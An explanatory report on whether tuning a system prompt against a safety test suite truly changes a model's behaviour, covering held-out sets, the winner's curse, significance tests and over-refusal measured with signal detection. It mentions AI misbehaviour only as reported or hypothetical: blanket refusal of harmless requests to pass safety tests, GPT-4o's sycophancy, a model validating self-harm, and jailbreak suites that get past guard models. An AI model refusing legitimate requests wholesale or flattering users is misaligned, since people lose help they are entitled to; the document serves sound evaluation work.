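# Does tuning a system prompt against a safety test suite really change a model's behaviour?

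## What is being tuned, and what would count as a real change

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a language model and expects the model to follow throughout. Chatbot users rarely see it. Each time they send a message, the software puts the system prompt ahead of it, and the model generates its reply from the combined text. Developers use these instructions to set tone and formatting and to keep the model from doing harm. When a model gives unsafe answers, developers often rewrite the system prompt, run a fixed set of safety tests, and keep the new wording if the score improves.

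Prompt tuning changes only the text a model is given and leaves its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) unchanged. The model's behaviour depends on both. The score on the safety tests may improve because the model now handles dangerous requests better. It may also improve by luck, because the model refuses more of everything, or because the new wording happens to suit the tests.

### Inside a system prompt

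Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes the instructions behind its consumer apps on its *System Prompts* page. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, covers bullet points, swearing and political even-handedness as well as safety, and some of its safety rules are specific. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no exact figures for diet or exercise anywhere in the conversation. It should also refuse to give technical details that could help someone make a weapon, however the user frames the request. Anthropic revises the text periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude with their own system prompts.

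The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these revisions, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its September 2026 successor, Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The newer prompt adds a long section on copyright and a paragraph on illegal drugs, which allows information on overdose signs and dangerous interactions but rules out dosing protocols. It also drops an instruction to warn abusive users once and then end the conversation. Willison concluded that the published text is incomplete, since the apps add instructions for particular tools and features. A developer who tunes a safety rule is therefore often editing one paragraph of a long document, and the other paragraphs may affect how that rule works.

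### How a safety suite produces a score

A safety suite is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes one public example, AILuminate, which the non-profit consortium runs. Its inputs cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. The testers feed each input to the system and record the response. A group of specialised models then marks whether each response violates a written standard. The unsafe rate is the share of responses marked as violations. When the inputs are attacks, researchers usually call this figure the attack success rate. MLCommons counts over 24,000 inputs per language, half public for practice and half private for the official test.

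MLCommons grades a system by comparing its unsafe rate with a reference built from two of the safest small open models. The grade is "Good" if the system's rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. A new prompt could cut a system's violations by almost two thirds without changing that grade, so anyone judging the prompt's effect needs the rates themselves.

Developers also keep private suites. Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Fable 5.1 describes one with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless. A parallel set of sensitive but legitimate requests measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic also tests the model in simulated conversations. Policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, another Claude model writes that user's messages, and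 the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

An unsafe rate depends on what the judge counts as unsafe. Anthropic grades conservatively. Many of the drug-related answers it flagged actively discouraged drug use but contained too much procedural detail, and another judge might have passed them.

### The tuning loop

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character and prompts at Anthropic, described how to tune a system prompt by hand in a December 2024 post that Willison reproduced on his blog. She borrowed the idea from programmers who write tests before code: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." Her method has four steps, which a chatbot for an imaginary bank can illustrate.

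1. Collect messages on which the model fails. The bank finds a dozen in which its chatbot helped someone get into another person's account.
2. Find a system prompt that makes those tests pass. The bank adds a rule against discussing access to accounts that belong to other people.
3. Look for messages to which the model misapplies the new rule, and repair it. A widow asks how to close her late husband's account and gets a refusal, so the bank writes an exception for bereavement.
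4. Extend the test set and go round again.

The widow matters because a score that counts only unsafe answers gives the bank no reason to look for cases like hers. A chatbot that refused every question about accounts would pass all of the original tests. Extending the test set also helps, but only for a while, because once a message has influenced the prompt's wording, the prompt has been tuned to pass it. This is how a tuned prompt overfits, doing better on its own tests than on other messages.

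A program can run much the same loop by proposing variants of a prompt, scoring them, keeping the best and repeating. In *SPRIG*, Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to expand 300 human-written instructions into 9,000, including reasoning advice, role-play and safety rules. In each round, a small model trained to predict scores removed the weaker half of the candidate prompts. The program made new prompts from the rest by adding, deleting, swapping, rephrasing and merging instructions, or by combining two prompts, then ran a sample of 100 on 42 benchmarks to get real scores. After 25 rounds, the researchers chose the prompt with the best accuracy on a validation set. It did about 10% better than a blank system prompt on questions that the search had not used. The search targeted accuracy in areas such as mathematics and reasoning, not safety, though a safety suite could replace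 the benchmarks. The larger gains did not carry over to other models of similar size, and the optimised system prompts alone brought no statistically significant improvement on bigger models from the same families. Such a program also doesn't check how a prompt affects cases that the score leaves out.

### Why developers use the prompt

Prompts are easy to change, and the change takes effect at once. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Askell described the system prompt as a way to patch problems in a trained model, "less robust but faster" than other solutions. She also said that an absolute-sounding rule, such as a "never" in capitals, is a nudge that she hopes will cut a bad habit from 20 or 30% of replies to a couple of per cent.

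OpenAI relied on that speed in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, led it to flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. The next day they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

A bad edit is just as easy to remove. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to its programming assistant's system prompt to limit the length of replies. The line made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

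Many companies also have little choice but to edit the system prompt, because they rent a model through an API and can't access its weights. Even a company that owns the weights may find a fault too late to train it away. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, so it added wording to the app's system prompt to steer the model away from this. Anthropic reports that the edit "partially mitigated" the weakness.

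### Three claims that a better score may seem to support

A developer might compare several wordings of a system prompt and keep the one that scores best on the suite. Here, that wording is the tuned prompt, and the one in use before it is the baseline prompt. The unsafe rate is lower with the tuned prompt, but the model has not changed. Its weights are the same, and anyone who runs it without the new wording gets the old behaviour back.

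A system prompt can change a model's internal processing as well as its output. Zhang and colleagues found that, across 420 questions, the optimised system prompt moved the internal activations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a markedly different region. But the effect depends on the prompt being present. A company that licenses a model through an API because of its score in somebody else's app may get the model without the system prompt that produced the score.

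A narrower claim is that *the model with this prompt behaves better on this suite*. The score supports that claim if the difference is too large to be chance. The improvement can still be worth very little, as an example from the Lex Fridman Podcast shows. Claude had learned in training to start its replies with "Certainly". Askell wrote a rule that listed many such openers, because the model would otherwise replace the word with another affirmation. A rule against "Certainly" alone could have scored perfectly on a test that looked for that word, while users still got "Absolutely" and "Of course".

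A developer generally wants to know whether the model with this prompt behaves better on the inputs it will receive. From here on, "real behavioural change" means that kind of improvement. A prompt that reliably prevents harm while it is in place therefore counts, even though the model's weights stay the same.

*New Report*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes a similar statistical distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider margins of error because they must allow for the choice of questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. By the same reasoning, this could also happen with two prompts on one model.

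Real use requires more than generalised accuracy, because people send a chatbot many things that do not resemble the test questions. MLCommons warns that the inputs in its AILuminate benchmark are not real user messages. Experts wrote all of them to be clear-cut and easy to assess. MLCommons adds that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

### The with-and-without comparison

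To find out whether a gain extends beyond the suite, a developer has to compare the baseline and tuned prompts again, on inputs that differ from the suite in some stated way. This re-test should use the same inputs, model, settings and judge for both prompts. The difference between their unsafe rates then estimates the effect of the tuning.

An old score for the baseline prompt is a poor substitute for rerunning the tests with that prompt. Anthropic cautions that its figures for earlier models vary from one system card to the next because it routinely updates its evaluations. Testing without a system prompt, as Anthropic does for one of its two published configurations, measures the effect of the whole prompt. The paragraph that the developer has just rewritten may account for all of that effect or none of it.

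Re-tests come in many kinds, and a common yardstick makes them easier to compare. Retained gain is the improvement on the re-test divided by the improvement on the suite:

retained gain = (baseline unsafe rate − tuned unsafe rate, on the re-test) ÷ (baseline unsafe rate − tuned unsafe rate, on the suite)

The ratio was made up for this report and is not an established statistic. In an invented example, tuning cuts the unsafe rate on the suite from 30% to 6%, a gain of 24 points. On new items, the baseline prompt again gives 30% and the tuned prompt gives 12%, a gain of 18 points. The retained gain is 18 ÷ 24, or 75%. The table compares this example with two others in which the new items are easier or harder.

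| Inputs | Baseline prompt | Tuned prompt | Gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 30% | 6% | 24 points | – |
| New items, equally hard | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 75% |
| New items, easier | 13% | 12% | 1 point | 4% |
| New items, harder | 50% | 26% | 24 points | 100% |

The tuning had almost no effect on the easy items and kept its full effect on the hard ones. A developer who ran only the tuned prompt would see failure rates of 12% on the easy items and 26% on the hard ones, and would probably be happier with the 12%. A re-test without the baseline prompt measures how often the system now fails, which is well worth knowing, but not how much the tuning contributed.

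The ratio can mislead on its own, so the four unsafe rates need to be printed beside it. If the baseline rate on new items is 10% and the tuned prompt lowers it to 2%, the retained gain is only 33%, even though the prompt has removed four fifths of the failures, just as it did on the suite. The ratio is also unreliable when gains are small. If a system starts with an unsafe rate of about 5%, it can improve by at most five points, so a chance difference of one point on the re-test moves the ratio by 20 percentage points or more.

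The same comparison works on a single line of a prompt. Before Anthropic shipped its limit on reply length, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. When complaints about quality led to an investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop for both models they tested.

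## Holding items back and ruling out luck

The simplest re-test uses a held-out set, which contains new items of the same kind as those in the suite, none of which played any part in writing, revising or choosing the prompt. The tuned prompt may have scored best of many wordings on the suite by luck, or it may suit those particular items because its writer had seen them. Neither advantage carries over to the held-out set.

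### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose a developer writes 24 prompts that are all equally good. With any of them, the model responds unsafely to half of the requests that matter. The developer tests each prompt on 10 requests. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) = 0.158, or 15.8 percentage points.

Some prompts will score 30% and others 70% by chance, even though all are equally safe, and the developer keeps the one with the lowest score. The lowest of 24 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.95 standard errors below the centre, which here is about 31 points. The chosen prompt therefore seems to have an unsafe rate of 19%, but on new requests its rate goes back to 50%.

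| Items per prompt | Standard error | How much better the best of 24 looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | about 31 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | about 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | about 4 points |

Trying fewer prompts helps only partly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as 1.03 for the best of four and 1.77 for the best of 16, so choosing the best of four prompts on 10 items would still inflate the winner's score by 16 points.

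Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen even if nobody copies test items into the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends that researchers who use prompts to label texts choose a prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The model doesn't learn from the items, but choosing a prompt by its score on them biases that score.

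The figures in the table assume that the 24 scores are independent, as if each prompt were tested on its own 10 requests. In practice, every prompt is tested on the same 10. An easy set raises all the scores, which doesn't help any one prompt to win, and variants of one prompt tend to fail on the same requests. Both effects narrow the spread of scores and shrink the winner's false advantage, so the 31 points are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

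Hu and Tang measured the inflation. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection items. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items. When a run used only 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

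Part of the problem was that few candidates were good. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the instruction they would replace. When few candidates are real improvements, a search will mostly pick ones that scored well by luck. Two established optimisation programs had the same problem. With 16 validation items, the measured gains were too high by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

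A developer can estimate how large a gain luck alone could produce in a particular search. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, took the item-by-item differences in score between a chosen prompt and its starting prompt and shifted them so that they averaged zero. They then flipped the signs at random to create imaginary prompts with no real advantage. They created as many of these as the search had tried, kept the best one, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The table gives their results for two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on DeepSeek V4 Flash. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, and MATH-500 is a set of maths problems.

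| Search | Candidates scored | Median gain from luck alone | Gain on selection items | Change on test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | −0.8 points |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 5.9 points | 0.8 points | −6.2 points |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.2 points | 6.0 points | +0.4 points |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 1.9 points | 6.0 points | +4.4 points |

Two of the searches gained six points on their selection items. One had tried 20 candidate prompts, enough for luck alone to commonly produce a gain that large, and almost none of the gain remained on the held-back test items. The other had tried only three, and its gain was larger than luck produced in 95% of the simulations. Most of that gain remained on the test items. Anyone who reports a tuned prompt's score should therefore also report how many prompts they tried.

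A large gain in the selection score can fail to carry over to the test score. On another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

### A search over safety prompts

These experiments mostly concern accuracy. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) ran a search of this kind on safety. He wrote four short instructions for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Two were to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and two were to refuse requests for malware. Switching each instruction on or off gives 16 prompts. He paired each prompt with three settings of a filter, a separate classifier that could replace a harmful response with a refusal, for a total of 48 combinations.

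Abdulkadir scored all 48 combinations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. He also used an optimisation program to search for a good combination faster. It ran 24 trials with 10 items from each dataset, the same numbers as in the example above, and he then re-scored its top five on the 50-item sets. Re-scoring removes some of the luck. But the study had no more than those 50 items per dataset, and he had already used them to rank the 48 combinations, so none of the scores comes from items he had held back. Abdulkadir warns that the samples are small and the margins of error wide.

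His full table shows little sign that the instructions helped against attacks. Without the filter, 98% of jailbreaks succeeded when the model had none of the four instructions, and 96% to 100% succeeded when it had some or all of them. With 50 items, that range is 48 to 50 successes.

The differences between combinations of instructions in the malware results were no larger than luck could produce. Reporting only the best combination would suggest an improvement, since its rate was 0.44, compared with 0.48 without instructions. But the 15 combinations ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 and averaged 0.50, and eight of them did worse than no instructions. Their standard deviation was about 4 points. Luck alone would produce about 7 if each combination had its own 50 items, and somewhat less if they shared the same items.

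The filter settings give a second clue. Under the "mild" setting, the filter replaced a response if the classifier put the probability of harm at 0.5 or more, and under the "strict" setting only at 0.8 or more. Despite its name, "strict" is the laxer setting, and "mild" blocks everything that "strict" would block and more. Yet without any instructions, the malware rate was 0.38 under "strict" and 0.44 under "mild". Abdulkadir cites the drop from 0.48 to 0.38 as a benefit of filtering. The laxer setting can't really be the safer one, and the difference between the two is three responses out of 50. The model's replies vary from run to run, so the filter most likely received different responses under each setting. The other rows support this. Of the 14 combinations of instructions for which the table lists both settings, "mild" had the lower malware rate in 10 and "strict" in two.

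That 0.38 is also tied for the lowest malware rate in the table. A developer who chose by that column could easily have shipped the weaker filter with no safety instructions.

### How much of a gain survives on new items

Luck explains only part of the gap between a suite score and a held-out score, because the writer of a prompt usually reads the failures and edits the prompt to fix them. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) studied this kind of tuning in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models over up to three rounds. GPT-5 saw every item the model got wrong and, from the second round, which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. This feedback came from two sets of items, and the second, the validation set, was also used to choose a prompt. A third set was held out until the end.

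Across the seventeen runs that produced an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the held-out test items. This means 66% of the gain carried over to the test items, though the paper's text also gives a figure of about 61%. Twelve of the runs improved validation accuracy, but in three of those the edited prompt got one fewer test item right than the starting prompt.

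The gains varied widely around the average. PUPA, a benchmark close to safety, requires the model to remove private details from a request before passing it to another system. Tuning raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on PUPA by 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on the test. On a legal task, deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay, the same model gained 20 points on validation but only 2 on the test. A developer who looked only at the validation scores would have thought the two gains were about equal.

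In a separate run on the hearsay task, with an earlier version of their program, Mitra and Mahmud also let the test items leak into the feedback given to GPT-5. The original prompt got 44 of 64 test items right. GPT-5's tuned prompt got 47 right (73.4%) without the leak and 61 right (95.3%) with it. A developer who tunes a prompt on a safety suite and then reports its score on that suite has the same leak.

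A rule can suit a particular set of test items without quoting any of them, so searching the prompt for copied items is not enough to catch this. In the main runs, Mitra and Mahmud looked for eight-word sequences that a prompt shared with the benchmark. They found none in 16 of the 19 prompts, and only stock phrases in the other three.

### Prompts that pile up narrow rules

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest how this happens. Each round of feedback highlights a few failures, and the quickest fix is to add a rule for each. The prompt grows longer while its rules apply to fewer and fewer inputs. In a counting task, for example, a rule to list each item before giving the total applies broadly, while a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes come up.

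The researchers combine the two tendencies in a formula for a prompt's inefficiency:

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

Models process text as word fragments called tokens. A rule's scope is how relevant it is to an average input, from 0 (never relevant) to 1 (always relevant). In an invented example, a 60-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.7 scores 60 × (1 − 0.7) = 18. If tuning lengthens it to 300 tokens and the average scope drops to 0.1, it scores 300 × (1 − 0.1) = 270. Fu and colleagues don't calculate actual scores, because nobody can determine a rule's scope from its wording. Their program, TextReg, measures length directly and uses a language model to judge whether an edit has made the rules narrower. It then steers the next rewrite towards shorter or more general wording.

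In one experiment, optimisers tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, and the prompts were then tested on puzzles with five and seven. TextGrad, an older optimiser, expanded the prompt from 41 tokens to 351, and accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg produced a 160-token prompt that reached 47.0%. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since a third optimiser's prompt had only 131 tokens and reached 43.9%.

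On held-out puzzles with three objects, TextGrad's prompts scored slightly higher than TextReg's, at 92.2% against 91.5% on one type of puzzle and 89.8% against 86.0% on the other. On the larger puzzles they scored 5 to 9 points lower. Someone choosing between the prompts using an ordinary held-out set, drawn from the same source as the tuning items, would therefore have picked the one that generalised less well. The researchers tuned on one model and ran the larger puzzles on four others, which accounts for part of the reversal. When they tuned and tested on the same model, TextReg led by about 2 to 3 points on one of the seven-object tasks.

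The account fits safety prompts only in part. Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so nearly every safety rule has a low scope, but some narrow rules are worth keeping. The imaginary bank's exception for bereaved customers applies to very few messages, but without it the chatbot would again refuse the widow. Fu and colleagues tested reasoning and arithmetic, and Mitra and Mahmud tested mostly law, general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Neither paper establishes how much of a safety gain usually survives.

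### What to hold back

TextReg's result is a reason to split a suite in more than one way. The usual method is to shuffle the items and set some aside. This protects against luck and against rules that fit single items, but the same people probably wrote both sets, in the same style and with the same idea of what a dangerous request looks like. A developer can also hold back everything from one source, such as a public dataset or one contractor's messages. Closely related items, including rewordings of one request, belong on the same side of the split.

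Developers can also hold back a whole type of harm to test whether a prompt makes the model more careful in general. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, sorts its 12 hazards into physical, non-physical and contextual groups (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). A developer might tune on the first two groups and test on the third, where the danger depends on the situation. If the unsafe rate falls there as well, the prompt has probably made the model more careful in general. If it doesn't, the new wording may still work well for the harms it names. There is no reason to expect the bank's rule about other people's accounts to prevent bad medical advice, so it would be odd to count that failure against it.

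Scores can change a lot when test items come from a new source. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before a chatbot answers them. He used 1,300 items from public datasets and wrote 145 new ones, many of which hid a harmful aim behind a business or research purpose. The best guard model on the public items, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error with 145 items is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the 57-point gap.

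Overfitting to public datasets or the difficulty of the new items could explain the drop. Young wrote the new items to be hard to detect, and he notes that he can't prove the guard models had seen the public ones in training. The change in ranking is stronger evidence of overfitting than the drop, because greater difficulty alone would not obviously reverse the order. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 60.9% on the public items and 51.0% on the new ones, where it overtook Qwen3Guard.

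Over-blocking might explain the smallest gaps, though. Of the 145 new items, 135 were requests that a guard model should block, so a model that blocks more of everything has an advantage. The two models with the smallest gaps, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, also did worst on harmless requests, classifying only about 65% of them correctly. Young's results are a strong reason not to rely on a public score, but they are weaker evidence of which guard model generalises best.

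Unlike prompts, guard models have weights set by training. A developer re-testing a prompt can also run the baseline prompt on the new items to see whether those items are simply harder, a comparison Young lacked.

### Lock the final set and look once

The developer should settle the items, the two prompts, the model settings and the judge before the final test, then run it once. If the developer edits the prompt after a disappointing result and reruns the test, the new score will be biased in the same way as the suite score.

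*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) checked whether an optimiser had discarded any prompts better than the ones it returned, using archives of 138 distinct prompts from 12 runs. On the test data, the best archived prompt seemed to beat the returned one by 0.021. After a correction for picking the best of several, the difference was −0.001, and the margin of error ruled out any advantage above 0.011. A developer who switched to the archived prompt would have reported a higher score without improving the prompt.

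Rerunning the baseline also corrects for how the test messages were chosen. Many suites begin as collections of failures, like the dozen bad answers that the bank gathered before it edited its prompt, so the baseline's unsafe rate on those messages starts at 100%. But a model's replies vary, and some of those messages might draw a bad answer only half the time. The rate would then fall on a second run even with the same prompt. A developer who didn't rerun the baseline would wrongly attribute that drop to the tuned prompt.

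### Comparing the two prompts item by item

The unsafe rates before and after tuning don't show how many individual responses changed. Mitra and Mahmud therefore count recoveries, the items a model got wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one, and regressions, which went the other way. For a safety suite, a recovery is an unsafe response that became safe. On the hearsay task, tuning changed the total score by one item for each of the two models, up for one and down for the other. But of the 49 outcomes, 13 changed for one model and 17 for the other. A developer would want to read the regressions, since the model handled those cases correctly with the old prompt.

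The same counts feed a significance test called McNemar's test. Items with the same outcome under both prompts contain no information about which is better, so the test ignores them. If the prompts were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a recovery as a regression, like the toss of a coin. Young uses the common formula

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of changed items in each direction. A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. With few changed items, it is better to work out the coin-toss probability exactly. The table does this for four of Mitra and Mahmud's held-out tests. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two prompts were equally good.

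| Task and model | Recoveries | Regressions | Change in accuracy | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +26.3 points | 0.002 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +23.8 points | 0.013 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 3 | +10.5 points | 0.34 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +2.0 points | 1.00 |

In the third row, a ten-point gain on a held-out set could easily be luck. It is no more surprising than getting seven heads and three tails in ten coin flips.

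The test also limits how small the final set can be. Five recoveries and no regressions give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. If the baseline prompt fails on fewer than six of the final items, the improvement can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the tuned prompt passes every item. If the baseline's unsafe rate is 5%, the final set needs about 120 items to produce six failures on average.

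Measuring a modest gain takes more items. Suppose tuning turns 10% of items from unsafe to safe and 5% from safe to unsafe, for a net gain of five points. With 64 items, the standard error of that gain is 4.8 points, about as large as the gain itself. With 240 items, it is 2.5 points. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's experiments, using 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

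McNemar's test applies to one tuned prompt, chosen beforehand, on items that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang point out that its guarantee no longer holds if a developer first picks the best of several candidates or uses the same items in every round. A developer who tests several finished prompts on the final set needs a stricter threshold. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Young made 45 comparisons between guard models and so required a p-value below 0.0011. Mitra and Mahmud reported nine combinations of task and model, which would lower the threshold to 0.0056. Only the first row of the table above would pass.

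Some outcomes change even when the prompt doesn't. Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged IFBench prompt twice on the same 42 items, and one outcome changed. In their main run with the same model, ten changed after an edit. They had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. A chatbot on ordinary settings may vary more, so it is worth running the baseline twice to see how many outcomes change without an edit.

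The test also doesn't cover luck in the tuning process, which matters when recommending a method rather than a single prompt. In *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, imranahamed (2026) ranked three optimisers by how well their prompts resisted attack, using one run of each and five tasks. After two more runs with different random seeds, the optimiser in first place had fallen to last on the harder attack, which he noted in a correction at the top of his post.

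### When the tuned prompt never fails

Even if a developer finds no unsafe responses on the final set, the true unsafe rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit on that rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

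| Items without a failure | Upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that receives a million requests of this kind a month could still give almost 10,000 unsafe responses a month after a clean run of 300 items. The limit also holds only for requests like those in the test, and people trying to break a system don't choose their messages at random. The rule doesn't work on the suite that guided the tuning, because the developer kept editing until the failures went away.

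### Keeping a final set fresh

If each test set can be used only once, a team that revises its prompt every few weeks needs a new set for every revision. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015 and which Giummarra and colleagues cite as a remedy for repeated testing, can make a set last longer. A program controls access to the held-out items. For each new prompt, it compares the score on the working items with the score on the held-out ones. If the two roughly agree, the developer learns only that the working score is sound. If they disagree, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. When the allowance runs out, the set needs replacing. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single item, so the method suits sets of thousands better than sets of fifty.

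A team can also let someone else keep the final set. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says that several suppliers wrote more than twice as many items as the AILuminate benchmark needed, and that MLCommons then split them into a public and a private half. Developers can tune on the public half and have MLCommons run the private one. A good result on the private half is evidence against luck and rules that fit single items. It is weaker evidence about requests from other sources, since the same pool of suppliers wrote both halves.

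Hidden items may not stay hidden, because testing a commercial model means sending it every item through the API, and the company that runs the model may log them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, warn that logged items can end up in later training data. This would lower the unsafe rate on those items for the baseline and tuned prompts alike, leaving the tuned prompt less to improve and making the whole system look safer than it is. They also worry about trust, because outsiders can't check a secret test and its owner may have customers to please. They propose the approach already used by college admissions tests such as the SAT, which is to keep the items secret and publish everything else, including what the test should measure, how it produces its scores and the evidence that it works.

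The remaining option is to make new items whenever the old ones are no longer useful. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that applies existing attack methods to 200 harmful goals, using four small open models to develop the attacks. The process then keeps the attacks that work on the most models and freezes them as a suite, so that every system is tested on the same items. Rerunning it with different random choices, models or attack methods yields a new suite with little human work. In one version, an average of 81.8% of the attacks succeeded against ten models that were not used to build the suite, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench, the older public suite that supplied the goals.

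The researchers were right to report results on other models, because they had chosen the attacks for their success against the four development models, and success rates on those four would suffer from the winner's curse. A developer who builds such a suite against their own chatbot has the same problem. They would keep the attacks that happened to beat the baseline prompt, so almost any other prompt would look like an improvement. It is safer to build the suite on other models and then run both the baseline and the new prompt on it. If a fresh suite uses the same goals and attack methods, only its items are new, so a prompt that has come to suit those methods may do well on every new version.

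## Checking harmless requests and the judge

If every request in a held-out set is harmful, a prompt that makes the model refuse everything will get a perfect score. A re-test therefore also needs harmless requests. It also needs a judge that labels responses equally accurately under both prompts, because a change in a response's wording can make a judge mislabel it even when the harm stays the same.

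### Discrimination and the threshold for refusing

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold. The scores for harmful requests form a bell curve, and those for harmless requests form an overlapping curve centred on a lower score. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). If the threshold drops, the model refuses more requests of both kinds, but d′ stays the same.

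Nobody has to observe the readings, because the two refusal rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, like a phishing filter blocking a genuine email. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.842 because 80% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0.842. The threshold, c, is zero when it is midway between the two peaks, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

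Suppose a model with the baseline prompt refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 0.842 + 1.282 = 2.12. With a tuned prompt, it refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, and its d′ is 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17. The suite score rises by 15 points, but the model is hardly any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The last row of the table shows a prompt that achieves the same suite score through better discrimination.

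| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Tuned, refuses more of everything | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Tuned, discriminates better | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The extra refusals matter more in practice than in percentage terms because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If a chatbot receives 10,000 sensitive-sounding messages and 100 of them are harmful, the prompt in the second row makes it refuse 15 more harmful messages than before and 1,980 more harmless ones.

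Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile. If d′ were 4, raising refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 95% would raise refusals of harmless ones from about 0.1% to 0.9%. A gain that comes from the threshold is a real change in behaviour, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. How many more depends on how well the model could already tell the two kinds of request apart.

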